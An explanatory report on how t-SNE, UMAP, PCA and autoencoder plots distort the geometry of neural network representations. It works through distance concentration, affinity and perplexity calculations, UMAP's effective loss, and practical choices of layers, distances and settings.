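# Reading t-SNE, UMAP and autoencoder plots of what a neural network has learned

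## Why a flat picture of a model's representations must distort distances

Dimensionality reduction replaces long lists of numbers with short ones, usually of two or three numbers, so that a person can plot them. Researchers use it to look at what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Common methods include principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP. Autoencoders, a kind of neural network, can do the same job. Each method produces a scatterplot with one dot per input. Unless the data were nearly flat to begin with, geometry forces the scatterplot to distort some distances badly, however good the algorithm is. Unlike on a street map, an inch can therefore represent different distances in different parts of the plot.

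### What researchers plot, and what they hope to see

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, and the next layer works from that list. The list is the input's *activation vector*, or *representation*, at that layer. If it holds 768 numbers, every input becomes one point in a space of 768 dimensions, the *original space*. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives 768 as the size for BERT, an early language model from Google, and 384 to 3,072 as typical for models that turn text into vectors. A reduction method turns these points into a two- or three-dimensional arrangement, which *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) calls a *map*.

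Nobody can look at 768 dimensions directly, so people use flat maps instead. *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015) gives several examples. One is a small network that classifies handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels each. The ten digits are tangled together in a plot of the raw pixels but much further apart in a plot of the network's 100-unit hidden layer, which is roughly what one would expect of a network trained to distinguish digits. A plot of a system that translated English into French was more surprising. Olah plotted the vector the system held at the end of each English sentence, and the sentences grouped mainly by their first word. He suggested that this was either because the system was about to produce its first French word or because the first word was harder to translate than the rest, but the plot doesn't show which explanation is right.

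People look at such a picture to learn which inputs the network treats alike, whether the inputs form groups, and how the groups relate. In Olah's map of Wikipedia articles, sports, music, films and biological species form large clusters, and tennis forms a smaller one inside sports. Seeing whether two tennis articles sit together depends on short distances, but seeing whether films lie nearer to music than to species depends on long ones, which the methods that now dominate distort most.

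### Distance, similarity and clusters

In this report, *distance* means Euclidean distance unless stated otherwise. To calculate it, we subtract one vector from the other, square each coordinate of the result, add the squares and take the square root. In two dimensions this is Pythagoras' theorem.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors. It is their scalar product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Researchers often prefer it because a vector's length may reflect something unrelated to meaning, such as how frequent a word is. If every vector has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so both measures rank neighbours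 in the same order.

A point's *nearest neighbour* is the other point closest to it, and its *k* nearest neighbours are the *k* closest other points. A *cluster* is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to points outside the group. Clustering programs make this loose definition precise in different ways, which is one reason two programs can group the same data differently.

### A short history of the methods

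PCA, which dates from the 1930s, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A PCA map keeps the first two of these coordinates and drops the others. Multidimensional scaling starts from the distances between all pairs of points and looks for a flat arrangement that matches them as closely as possible. According to *FUnc-SNE* (Lambert, Couplet and colleagues, 2024), researchers relied mostly on these two methods for visualisation until 2002. Large distances dominate both calculations, so both tend to show the broad layout and miss fine detail.

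In 2002 Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Roweis proposed Stochastic Neighbor Embedding, which aims to keep each point's neighbours near it instead of matching distances. An *autoencoder* offers another way to make a flat picture. It is a network with an encoder, which compresses each input to a short *latent vector*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the input and the rebuilt version. *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) showed how to train deep autoencoders by starting the weights close to a good solution. If the central layer has only two units, the latent vector gives the input's coordinates on a plot. The paper's two-unit autoencoder separated handwritten digits more clearly than the first two principal components did.

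t-SNE and UMAP are *neighbour-embedding methods*, which arrange points so that near neighbours in the original space stay near in the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 as a revision of the 2002 method, SNE, whose maps crowded points together in the middle. McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP in 2018. It is faster and has a similar aim, but its theoretical basis is in topology.

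A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder, like an ordinary autoencoder, but serves a different purpose. Researchers train it on a model's activation vectors, and its latent vector is usually longer than its input, with only a few units active at once. They hope that each unit will stand for one recognisable concept. Each unit has a direction in the original space, and researchers often plot thousands of these directions with UMAP, which distorts the distances between them as any flat picture would.

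### Two hundred points that cannot fit

On a flat sheet of paper, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. In three-dimensional space four points can be equidistant, and in general a space of *m* dimensions allows *m* + 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton give the example of eleven equidistant points in ten dimensions, which no flat map can show faithfully.

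To see how much a flat map must distort distances, we can start with 200 points that are all the same distance from one another, which is easy to arrange in a space of 768 dimensions, and draw them on a page in any way we like. We choose the unit of length so that the smallest gap between two dots is 1, and call the largest gap *D*.

Discs of radius 1/2 drawn around the 200 dots do not overlap, because no two dots are closer than 1, so their total area is 200 × π/4. If *D* is the largest distance between any two dots, any two points in the discs are at most *D* + 1 apart, because each lies within 1/2 of its dot. The isodiametric inequality, a standard result in geometry, limits the area of a flat region in which no two points are more than *D* + 1 apart to π(*D* + 1)²/4. So 200 is at most (*D* + 1)², and *D* is at least √200 − 1, about 13.1.

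If 200 points are all equally far apart in a model's representation space, a flat map must place some pair at least 13 times as far apart as another. This minimum ratio rises to 30 for 1,000 points and 99 for 10,000. A three-dimensional map reduces the distortion, but the ratio for 200 points is still at least about 4.8.

The argument doesn't depend on the method or the data, so it applies to PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, autoencoders and any future method. For any 200 dots on a page, the largest distance between two dots is at least 13 times the smallest. This does no harm if the original distances vary as widely, but it distorts them if they are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions.

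### Why high-dimensional data come close to this case

If each coordinate of each vector is an independent random draw, the squared distance between two vectors is a sum of many independent terms, one per dimension, and such sums stay close to their average. Lopez Fune calculates that the typical distance then grows in proportion to √*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions, while the spread around it stays about the same. The spread as a share of the distance therefore shrinks like 1/√*m*, an effect called the *concentration of distances*.

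For coordinates from the standard bell curve the numbers are easy to work out:

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Spread (standard deviation) | Spread as a share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | about 1 | 42% |
| 300 | 24.5 | about 1 | 4% |
| 3,072 | 78.4 | about 1 | 1.3% |

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions. Most were around 25, and none were below 20. Angles behave the same way. The cosine similarity of two independent random vectors centred on zero shrinks towards 0 as the number of dimensions *m* increases, again like 1/√*m*, so after scaling to length 1, nearly every pair is about √2 apart.

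Among 200 random points in 300 dimensions, the farthest pair is only about 1.4 times as far apart as the nearest. On the page, that ratio is at least 13, by the disc argument. The map's scale must therefore be at least nine times as large for one pair of points as for another.

The classical theorem on concentration holds that, as dimensions are added, the gap between the nearest and the farthest point grows more slowly than the distances themselves. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* corrects the misreading that near and far merge. For independent, identically distributed coordinates, *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) derives that the gap tends to a constant that depends on the number of points but not on the number of dimensions. Real groups can therefore survive in high dimensions. Suppose two round clouds of random points in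 300 dimensions have a spread of 1 in every direction and centres 10 apart. A straight cut between them separates the clouds almost perfectly, but two points in the same cloud lie about 24.5 apart and two points in different clouds about 26.5, only 8% more. A drawing to scale, if one could exist, would hardly show the two groups.

The coordinates of activation vectors are correlated, and the points may lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. How much a flat picture must distort distances depends on the dimension of that surface, called the *intrinsic dimension*. This is often still too high for a page. Van der Maaten and Hinton put it at roughly ten for images of handwritten digits, and Lambert and colleagues expect it to be well over two or three for most datasets.

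Even ten dimensions are enough to make a flat picture distort distances. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. If points fill the ball evenly, fewer than one in a thousand lie within half the radius, and nearly all the others are at a moderate distance from the centre. A flat plot doesn't have enough area for so many moderately distant points, so keeping the short distances accurate means placing most of these points much too far away. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem, and t-SNE is designed to address it by letting moderate distances grow.

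Distances between a language model's vectors for text passages can also be concentrated, though less tightly than in the random example. Nielsen and colleagues fed 50,000 short passages from each of three collections to five open models of about seven billion parameters, then compared the passages' last-layer vectors. In every model the smallest distance was well above zero. In Pythia, for passages from books, no two vectors were closer than 15 and only two distances were below 20. They also compared the models' vectors for individual vocabulary items. Those distances were concentrated in Pythia and OPT, but ranged down to zero in OLMo, Mistral and Llama. Researchers can find out which case applies by plotting a histogram of the original distances before drawing a map.

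Distances in the original space can also be misleading. Nielsen and colleagues found *hubs*, vectors that were among the ten nearest neighbours of 100 or more others. The hubs among the text passages were not similar in meaning to the passages around them, so a map that preserved every neighbour could still put unrelated texts side by side.

### Linear and non-linear distortion

PCA projects the points orthogonally onto a plane, so two points can appear closer together than they are in the original space, but never farther apart. The proportion by which the distance shrinks depends only on the direction of the line between them, not on where in the data they lie.

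In the two-cloud example above, given plenty of points, PCA finds the line through the two centres and draws the centres about 10 apart, which is their true separation. Two points in the same cloud, 24.5 apart in the original space, land about 2 apart on the page. Although PCA only shrinks distances, the picture greatly exaggerates the contrast between "same cloud" and "different cloud". Unless the plotting software rescales the axes, two dots on a PCA map are at least as far apart in the original space as they are on the map, but dots that look close may be any distance apart. PCA also reports the share of the variance that the two plotted directions hold, which measures the overall loss. For the 200 equidistant points that share is about 1%, and no plane is better than any other.

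A non-linear map doesn't have to follow this rule. It can stretch the data in one place and shrink them in another, which is why people use it. If the points lie on a rolled-up sheet, a linear projection puts the layers on top of one another, but a non-linear map can unroll them. Some non-linear methods still try to preserve distances, and McInnes and colleagues group one of them, Sammon mapping, with PCA for this reason. UMAP instead measures distances from each point relative to how far away that point's own neighbours are, so a tight group and a loose one can come out the same size. *The UMAP Isn't the Territory* (Tjan, 2026) describes the information that remains as "who is near whom".

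Some of this distortion is not geometrically necessary. Lambert and colleagues tested methods on a flat sheet bent into an S in three dimensions, which can be flattened without changing any length along its surface. PCA kept the S but squashed the sheet's width, so points from separate parts were mixed together. t-SNE kept most neighbours together but tore the sheet, in places that varied with the settings. Changing only the number of points produced maps that looked almost entirely different. When they drew a tenth as many points from the bottom half of the S as from the top, t-SNE shrank the bottom half and at some settings cut it off, although the sheet had not changed. In a plot of a network's representations, the researcher chooses the inputs, so a topic may look small or detached only because it has few examples.

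## How t-SNE and UMAP compute a map

t-SNE converts distances, both in the original space and on the page, into *affinities*, weights that are large for likely neighbours and close to zero for other pairs, and then moves the dots until the two sets of affinities agree as well as possible. UMAP links each point to its neighbours in a graph and uses forces to lay the graph out on the page. Both programs discard information at several steps, and these losses explain much of the odd behaviour of the finished maps.

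### From distances to affinities

t-SNE centres a bell curve (a Gaussian) on each point and reads off the curve's height at every other point. It then divides each height by the sum of all the heights, so that the point's affinities add up to 1. The affinity from point *i* to point *j* is

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−*d*(*i*, *k*)² / 2σᵢ²)

where *d* is the distance in the original space, σᵢ is the width of the curve around *i*, and the sum runs over all points *k* other than *i*. Van der Maaten and Hinton read this number as the probability of picking *j* as a neighbour of *i*, if the chance of a pick is proportional to the height of the curve.

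Suppose the data consist of a point A and three others, B, C and D, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 4 from A, and that 2σ² = 1. The heights are e⁻¹, or 0.368, for B and e⁻⁴, or 0.018, for each of C and D. Dividing each height by their sum, 0.405, gives affinities of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. C is only twice as far from A as B is, but its affinity is about a twentieth of B's.

The user doesn't choose σ directly. The user chooses a *perplexity*, and the program searches for the width that produces it, separately for each point. Perplexity is 2 to the power *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the entropy of the point's affinities in bits. If a point's affinity is spread evenly over five neighbours, its perplexity is 5. In the example *H* is about 0.53 and the perplexity about 1.44, so A has, in effect, about one and a half neighbours. Changing the width changes this quickly:

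| Width of the curve | 2σ² | Affinity to B | Affinity to C and to D | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 0.99999 | 0.000006 each | 1.0002 |
| Original | 1 | 0.91 | 0.045 each | 1.44 |
| Double | 4 | 0.51 | 0.24 each | 2.80 |

At half the width, B is practically A's only neighbour. At double the width, the perplexity is close to 3, the maximum for three neighbours. Perplexity always rises with σ, so the program can find the width that gives a chosen perplexity by repeatedly halving an interval. For a perplexity of 2, the search gives σ ≈ 0.88 instead of the original 0.71, and the affinities become 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11.

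Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities for real data. According to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020), most current programs default to 30. To save time, these programs compute affinities only for each point's nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero. The number of neighbours is three times the perplexity. The choice of perplexity can change a map of real data considerably.

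Now suppose B, C and D are ten times farther away, at squared distances of 100, 400 and 400. The search returns a σ ten times as large, and the affinities are the same as before. A point in a crowded region and a point in a nearly empty one can therefore have identical affinities, so the map doesn't show which region was denser. It gives each point roughly the same amount of space, whatever area the points covered originally. This largely explains why t-SNE shrank the half with fewer points in the bent sheet that Lambert and colleagues tested.

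Dividing by the sum removes absolute scale. A point's affinities add up to 1 however far away its nearest neighbour is, so they show only how near its neighbours are relative to one another. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that multiplying every distance in the dataset by the same number, or adding the same amount to every squared distance, does not change the affinities.

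### One affinity for each pair

The affinity from A to C need not equal the affinity from C to A. To see this, place A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 2) and D at (0, −2), which gives the squared distances used above, and give every point a perplexity of 1.44. C has no closer neighbour than A, so the affinity from C to A is 0.88, although the affinity from A to C is only 0.045. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points, *n*:

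*p*(*i*, *j*) = [*p*(*j* | *i*) + *p*(*i* | *j*)] ÷ 2*n*

This gives 0.116 for A and C, and 0.227 for A and B, whose affinities are 0.91 in both directions. The affinity from A to B was twenty times that from A to C, but the new value for A and B is only about twice that for A and C.

Van der Maaten and Hinton average in this way to handle outliers. If t-SNE used one width for all points and normalised over all pairs at once, a remote point would have almost no affinity with any other point, and its dot could sit anywhere on the map with little effect on the quantity t-SNE minimises. With averaging, every point's joint affinities add up to more than 1/(2*n*), which is enough to give it a definite place. The drawback is that t-SNE ties even a very remote point to some neighbours, so the map doesn't show how remote it is.

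Much of the remaining detail in the affinities makes little difference to the map. Böhm and colleagues replaced the Gaussian affinities with a rule that gives the same affinity to every pair in which either point is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and zero to all other pairs. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the resulting map was almost identical to the default one. To a good approximation, then, distances in the data affect a t-SNE map only by determining which pairs of points are near neighbours.

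### The crowding problem and the heavy tail

t-SNE also needs affinities for the dots on the page. Its predecessor, SNE, used bell curves there too. The crowding problem means that many moderately distant points end up too far apart on the page. In SNE every such pair then pulls inwards, because its dots are farther apart than its affinity calls for. Each pull is tiny, but there are so many that together they crush the dots into the centre and close the gaps between clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that Sammon mapping has the same problem.

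UNI-SNE, an earlier attempt to fix this, added a slight repulsion between all pairs of points. This usually improved the maps, but if two parts of a cluster drifted apart early in the run, almost no force pulled them back together. Users therefore had to run plain SNE first and turn on the repulsion afterwards.

t-SNE changes the curve instead. For dots at positions *y* on the page, the affinity is

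*q*(*i*, *j*) = (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ ÷ *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of the same expression over all pairs, counted in both directions. This is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". It has a *heavy tail*, meaning that it falls slowly at long distances. At a distance of 3 the bell curve exp(−*d*²) has dropped to about 0.0001, but the t-curve is still at 0.1.

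To see what this does to a map, we can take the height of the bell curve at some distance and ask how far out the t-curve has the same height. Leaving the normalising sums aside, the answers are:

| Distance under the bell curve | Distance under the t-curve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 90 |

Close pairs stay roughly where they were, while moderately distant pairs can move very far apart and still match in affinity. This removes the inward pull that crushed SNE's maps, so the clusters spread out. Much of the white space between clusters in a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the choice of curve.

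At large distances, the t-curve approaches an inverse-square law. Van der Maaten and Hinton like this property because it makes the affinities of distant dots almost independent of the map's scale, so two large, distant clusters interact in much the same way as two single dots.

### Moving the dots

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

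Cost = Σ *p*(*i*, *j*) log [*p*(*i*, *j*) / *q*(*i*, *j*)]

which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The two possible mistakes don't cost the same. Take a pair of neighbours with *p* = 0.1 whose dots are so far apart that *q* = 0.001. If we lump all the other pairs together, the cost is about 0.37. The opposite mistake, with *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, puts two strangers side by side and costs about 0.10. Replacing 0.001 with one in a million raises the first cost to 1.06 and the second only to 0.105. Separating neighbours can cost any amount, but the cost of placing strangers together has a ceiling, because it comes only from the affinity they take away from other pairs. If t-SNE can't satisfy every pair, which is the usual case, it is cheaper to put some unrelated points next to each other than to split up neighbours.

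*Gradient descent* then lowers the cost by moving all the dots a little at a time in the direction that reduces it fastest. The slope of the cost for dot *i* is

4 Σⱼ [*p*(*i*, *j*) − *q*(*i*, *j*)] (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ) ÷ (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)

If *p* is larger than *q* for a pair, the two dots are too far apart and the step pulls them together; if *p* is smaller, the step pushes them apart. Böhm and colleagues split the formula into an attraction, which acts only between neighbours in the original space, and a repulsion, which acts between all pairs. The repulsion depends only on the dots' current positions, not on the data.

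The four points in the example already lie on a plane, so a perfect map exists. Suppose we start t-SNE from that map, with every dot in its true position:

| Pair | Affinity in the original space, *p* | Affinity on the perfect map, *q* | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.23 | 0.19 | Attraction |
| A and C | 0.12 | 0.08 | Attraction |
| B and C | 0.02 | 0.06 | Repulsion |
| C and D | almost 0 | 0.02 | Repulsion |

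The pairs with D match those with C by symmetry. These forces don't cancel, so t-SNE moves the dots away from a map that reproduces every distance exactly.

The dots start close together, originally in a tiny random cloud. For the first part of the run, the program multiplies every *p* by a constant, which is called *early exaggeration*. The *q* values still have to add up to 1, so nearly all of them are now too small to match, and the descent mainly pulls together the pairs with the largest *p*. Clusters become small and tight with empty space around them, so they can move past one another into a better arrangement before the program removes the constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. Böhm and colleagues report that modern programs multiply by 12 for 250 steps.

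The descent stops at a layout that no small movement can improve. There are many such layouts, and which one t-SNE reaches depends partly on where the dots started.

### UMAP: a graph laid out by forces

McInnes and colleagues derive UMAP from topology and category theory, but they also describe it as a computation on a weighted graph and advise readers who aren't interested in the theory to skip to that description.

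The first stage builds the graph. UMAP finds each point's *k* nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives each of them the weight

exp(−(*d* − ρ) / σ)

where *d* is the distance to that neighbour and ρ the distance to the nearest one. It chooses σ so that the point's weights add up to log₂ *k*. In the example A's neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 2. With *k* = 3 the weights have to add up to log₂ 3, or 1.58, so B has weight 1 and C and D have 0.29 each. The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, even if it is very far away, so density disappears here just as it does in t-SNE. McInnes and colleagues do this on purpose. They assume that the points are spread evenly over some curved surface, and when the points look uneven they let the unit of length vary from place to place.

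Two points can again have different weights for each other, *a* and *b*, and UMAP combines them as *a* + *b* − *ab*. This is the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities *a* and *b* happens. The link from A to C has weight 0.29, but the link from C to A has weight 1, because A is C's nearest neighbour. The combined weight is 0.29 + 1 − 0.29 = 1. A pair has no link if neither point is among the other's *k* nearest.

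The second stage lays out the graph. UMAP usually starts from a *spectral layout*, which it computes from the graph with linear algebra. It then goes through the links many times, picking each with a probability equal to its weight and pulling together the two dots it connects. After each pull, UMAP draws a few dots at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from each, a step called *negative sampling*. The forces shrink steadily to zero, so the dots come to rest.

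UMAP uses negative sampling to save time. MNIST's 70,000 images make about 2.4 billion pairs, and sampling avoids calculating a repulsion for each one. In McInnes and colleagues' published timings, UMAP mapped MNIST in 87 seconds, compared with 1,450 seconds for a standard t-SNE program and 292 for a faster one, FIt-SNE. Two years later, Böhm and colleagues described modern implementations of the two methods as comparable in speed.

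The forces come from a similarity between dots on the page, 1 ÷ (1 + *a d*²ᵇ), where *a* and *b* are now constants that depend on the *min-dist* setting, which controls how tightly dots may pack. With both constants at 1, this is t-SNE's heavy-tailed curve without the division by *Z*. Böhm and colleagues found that the maps changed little when they set both constants to 1, or when they replaced the link weights with a plain yes or no for whether two points are linked. Negative sampling has a large effect on the map, unlike these other differences between UMAP and t-SNE.

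### The loss that UMAP states and the one it minimises

According to McInnes and colleagues, UMAP minimises a *cross-entropy*. If μ is the weight of a pair in the graph and ν its similarity on the page, the pair contributes

−[μ log ν + (1 − μ) log(1 − ν)]

The first term pulls the two points together and the second pushes them apart. The pair's contribution is smallest when ν equals μ, so a perfect map would reproduce every weight in the graph. Nearly all pairs have no link, so their μ is 0 and the repulsion has its full weight of 1.

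The program doesn't apply that much repulsion. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's True Loss Function*, calculated the average effect of the random pulls and pushes and found that it corresponds to a different loss, one that depends on the size of the dataset. The attraction is as stated, but the weight of the repulsion is no longer 1 − μ. It is

(*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ) *m* ÷ 2*n*

where *m* is the number of random dots per pull, *n* is the number of points, and *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ here are the total link weights of the two points, typically close to log₂ *k*. (The formula assumes that the program also pushes the randomly drawn dots, which the standard version doesn't do. Damrich and Hamprecht found that this made no qualitative difference.) With the default settings and 70,000 points, the weight comes to about 0.0003, some 3,600 times weaker than the stated loss requires.

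They checked the calculation on gene-activity data from 86,024 cells of the worm *C. elegans*. The stated repulsion weight averaged 0.9999 over all pairs, while the largest effective weight for any pair was 0.0043. The stated loss was about a hundred times the loss on the pairs the program sampled, and it increased during much of the run. The effective loss decreased and matched the sampled loss almost perfectly.

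With so little repulsion, the best map has different similarities. For a pair with weight μ, and with *r* for the effective repulsion weight, the loss is smallest at

ν = μ ÷ (μ + *r*)

UMAP in effect rounds its graph weights to 0 or 1. For a weak link with μ = 0.2, the stated loss is lowest when the two points have a similarity of 0.2 in the map. The effective loss is lowest at 0.84 in a dataset of 500 points and at 0.999 in one of 70,000. For pairs without a link, both losses are lowest at 0.

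Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by reversing the weights of the links in the worm data, so that each cell's farthest listed neighbour had the largest weight and its nearest the smallest. The map was much the same, and they thought it was, if anything, slightly better. This suggests that UMAP's success doesn't depend on the weights that the topological theory supplies.

Böhm and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They wrote a version of UMAP that calculates the repulsion between all pairs instead of sampling pairs at random. To make its map of MNIST look like an ordinary UMAP map, they had to reduce the repulsion to a ten-thousandth of the stated strength. At full strength the dots ended up too far apart, and the map was worse than an ordinary one. The gap between the stated and the effective loss is therefore no additional reason to distrust UMAP's maps, because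 minimising the stated loss would have produced worse ones. It is less clear why the weaker repulsion works so well. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that it brings the total attraction and the total repulsion to a similar size, which makes gradient descent easier.

### Why UMAP's clusters are so tight

Damrich and Hamprecht also tested UMAP on data that was already two-dimensional. They scattered 1,000 points evenly over a flat ring, started UMAP from the original ring and let it run for 10,000 rounds. UMAP kept the circle but squeezed the band almost to a line. On UMAP's stated loss, where lower is better, the original ring scored 136,000 and UMAP's result about 70,000. A layout with all the points infinitely far apart would have scored better than both, at about 63,000.

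When Damrich and Hamprecht made the same ring one of twenty, spaced too far apart to affect one another's graph weights, its band collapsed completely. Most of the random pushes now came from dots in other rings, so fewer acted between dots in the same ring. The same effect appears in the worm data, where the seam cells have clear width in a PCA map but UMAP drew parts of the group almost as a thread.

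Thin strands and very compact clusters can therefore come from the method rather than the data, and more so as the dataset grows. A map of a model's full set of representations can look crisper than a map of a sample, even if the underlying geometry is the same.

t-SNE can produce the same look if its attraction is stronger. Böhm and colleagues left the exaggeration on for the whole run and found that t-SNE with a factor of about 4 closely resembled UMAP, on MNIST and on the other datasets they tried. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, explain the resemblance mathematically. t-SNE divides its similarities by *Z*, which changes as the dots move and ends at roughly 7 million for MNIST. Negative sampling has the same effect as fixing that constant at the number of pairs divided by *m*, about 490 million for MNIST. To make up for such a large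 constant, the similarities of neighbours have to be much larger, so their dots have to be much closer. By changing the constant alone, the researchers could move from maps like t-SNE's to maps like UMAP's and beyond, to a point where the clusters began to merge.

A map with tighter clusters can preserve fewer of each point's nearest neighbours. Böhm and colleagues measured the share of each point's 15 nearest neighbours in the original space that were still among its 15 nearest on the map. For MNIST, it was 34% with ordinary t-SNE and 12% with an exaggeration of 4. UMAP's figures were similar to those of t-SNE with that exaggeration on all the datasets they analysed. Its map of the digits therefore preserves fewer neighbours than ordinary t-SNE's, even though it looks cleaner.

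### What UMAP keeps of the global structure

UMAP's effective loss gives every pair of points without a link the same target similarity, 0, whether the points are moderately far apart or at opposite ends of the data. If no links join three clusters, the loss contains no information about which two are closer. The loss therefore gives little support to the claim by McInnes and colleagues that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE, if global structure means the distances between clusters.

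One source of the arrangement is the starting layout. According to Damrich and Hamprecht, Kobak and Linderman attributed UMAP's better global layouts to its informative start and found that t-SNE also captures more global structure when it starts in a similar way.

The other source is any links between clusters, and here UMAP's weak repulsion does help. Böhm and colleagues generated 20 clouds of 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, spaced along a straight line so that only a few links joined each cloud to the next. They started the methods from random positions so that the starting layout contained no information about the order. Ordinary t-SNE showed 20 clear clusters but lost their order completely. With an exaggeration of 2 it recovered pieces of the line, and with 30 it recovered nearly the whole line, but the separate clouds were almost invisible. UMAP again resembled t-SNE with an exaggeration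 of about 4. On MNIST, that amount of attraction brings together the digits 4, 7 and 9, which look alike, and also 3, 5 and 8, while ordinary t-SNE packs all ten clusters so closely that these groups are hard to see.

UMAP thus improves on ordinary t-SNE by showing which clusters have neighbours in common, but the lengths of the gaps between clusters are no more reliable. McInnes and colleagues write later in their paper that UMAP may not be the best choice for someone interested mainly in global structure. They also warn that it can find patterns in pure noise, especially when the sample is small.

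## Choosing a method and settings, and testing whether the map is stable

In *Stop Lying to Me*, Gamage, Cook and colleagues (2025) drew eight maps of one dataset with different methods and settings. Five maps each show three to six well-separated clusters, one shows branching strings, and in the other two the groups are barely separated. The researchers say analysts tend to pick maps with big gaps between clusters, although these gaps are almost always missing in a series of linear projections of the original data.

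It is therefore safer to make as many choices as possible before seeing a map, for reasons unrelated to its appearance, and then measure how much the map changes when they change.

### Which vectors to plot

A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so a map with one dot per text requires choosing or combining these vectors. Most current models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text, which makes it a natural choice. But the model also uses this vector to predict the next token, so texts may group by how they end or by what is likely to follow. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens weakens this effect, but averages of long texts vary less than averages of short ones, so text length can shape the map instead. A map with one dot per token shows how the model represents words in context,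 rather than whole texts.

Layers near the input tend to reflect the current word, and layers near the output tend to reflect the next word, so people interested in meaning often start with the middle layers. If the inputs have labels, a researcher can compare layers without plotting them by counting how often a point's nearest neighbours in the original space share its label. A researcher who picks the best of 30 layers this way should say so, because the map then shows only that at least one layer separates the labels.

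Colouring the dots by an incidental property, such as text length, last token or position in the source file, can help reveal a poor choice of layer or token. If the dots cluster by final punctuation mark, the map probably doesn't reflect meaning.

### Distance and preliminary PCA

Much of the current advice on these choices comes from a 2025 review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, whose 21 authors include developers of UMAP and several other methods. For a map of Wikipedia paragraphs, they scaled every text vector to length 1 so that Euclidean and cosine distance give the same neighbours. This is a sensible default for text unless vector length carries information the researcher wants, because scaling removes differences in length. Colouring an unscaled map by vector length shows whether length is driving the clusters.

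Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they look nearly identical. If we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. The Euclidean distance between them is 2 before and after. When all of a model's vectors share a large component, a researcher using cosine similarity should try subtracting the mean first.

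With Euclidean distance, if one coordinate ranges over thousands and the others over single digits, the map shows little except that coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation fixes this, but it also amplifies coordinates that contain only noise.

Many people run PCA before t-SNE or UMAP and keep perhaps 50 components, which removes noise and speeds up the search for neighbours. But this can also discard much of the variance. In one of de Bodt and colleagues' datasets, of mouse brain cells, 50 components kept 62.6% of the variance of the 3,000 genes they had selected. If a model encodes a distinction along a direction of low variance, PCA can delete it. Quality scores may not reveal the loss if they compare the map with the data after PCA, as de Bodt and colleagues' scores for these cells did. A simple check is to count how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours are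 the same before and after PCA.

### Matching the method to the question

De Bodt and colleagues ran six methods on four datasets, mostly at default settings. They measured large-scale accuracy by the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map, and local accuracy by the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that were still among its ten nearest on the map. The table gives their results for five of the methods on 485,859 Wikipedia paragraphs, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, and on the 23,822 mouse cells.

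| Method | Wikipedia: distance correlation | Wikipedia: neighbours kept | Mouse cells: distance correlation | Mouse cells: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.32 | under 1% | 0.92 | 2% |
| Multidimensional scaling | 0.63 | under 1% | 0.88 | 4% |
| PHATE | 0.14 | 2% | 0.34 | 19% |
| t-SNE | 0.27 | 26% | 0.45 | 46% |
| UMAP | 0.23 | 8% | 0.53 | 25% |

The usual advice is to use PCA or multidimensional scaling for questions about large distances and t-SNE or UMAP for questions about neighbours. The plots of the mouse cells support this advice. PCA shows the three major classes of cell, while t-SNE and UMAP show about a dozen families but not how the families group together.

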